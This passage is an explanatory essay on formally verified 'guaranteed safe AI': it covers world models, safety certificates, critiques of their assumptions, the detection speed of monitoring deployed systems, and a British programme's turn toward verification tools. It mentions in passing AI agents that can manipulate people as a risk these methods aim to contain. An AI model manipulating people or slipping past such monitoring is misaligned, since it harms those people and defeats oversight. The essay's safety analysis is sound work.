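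Testing can't cover every input and future situation, so *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that AI systems in safety-critical uses come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that together produce a quantitative guarantee. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, and compares this to the rules for selling drugs.

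Critics reply that most of the risk lies in the assumptions behind such numbers. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete symbolic rules, and that a verifier couldn't get good enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological modelling in some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

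*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that a model must be correct but need not be exact. For example, an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. Error sets, described in the section on wrong models, work the same way. The defence recommends the approach for electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

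This answer resolves only part of the disagreement. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a suitably cautious model of human psychology, and what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI were limited to verifiable tasks. The approach is meant to contain agents that can manipulate people, among other dangers, so a model that excludes human behaviour omits an important part of the risk.

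Another reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions, and a certificate at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer a certificate to an unexplained assurance, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This doesn't show that a reviewer could have a model they can check, because the system's knowledge may exist only inside a network that nobody can interpret or audit.

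Defenders of quantitative guarantees also recommend monitoring deployed systems for departures from the model. The guarantee assumes the model is accurate, and monitoring tests that assumption, so it is useful even with a guarantee, though a commenter on the same post objected that it would be pointless. How much monitoring helps depends on how quickly it detects a departure. If the chance of a costly step in the running example rises from 0.05 to 0.06, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 4,400 steps, or 44 episodes, to have a 90% chance of detecting the change. The chance of a catastrophe during those episodes is about 4%, compared with 0.6% under the original model.

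The British programme has changed its aims since 2024. It originally set out to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. By May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely, and AI was advancing faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and chose cybersecurity as its first application.

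Under the new plan, AI systems do the hard work of finding certificates, and a small trusted program checks them. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. For the exponential bound, people would have to judge whether the cost measures the harm and whether the evidence supports the model.
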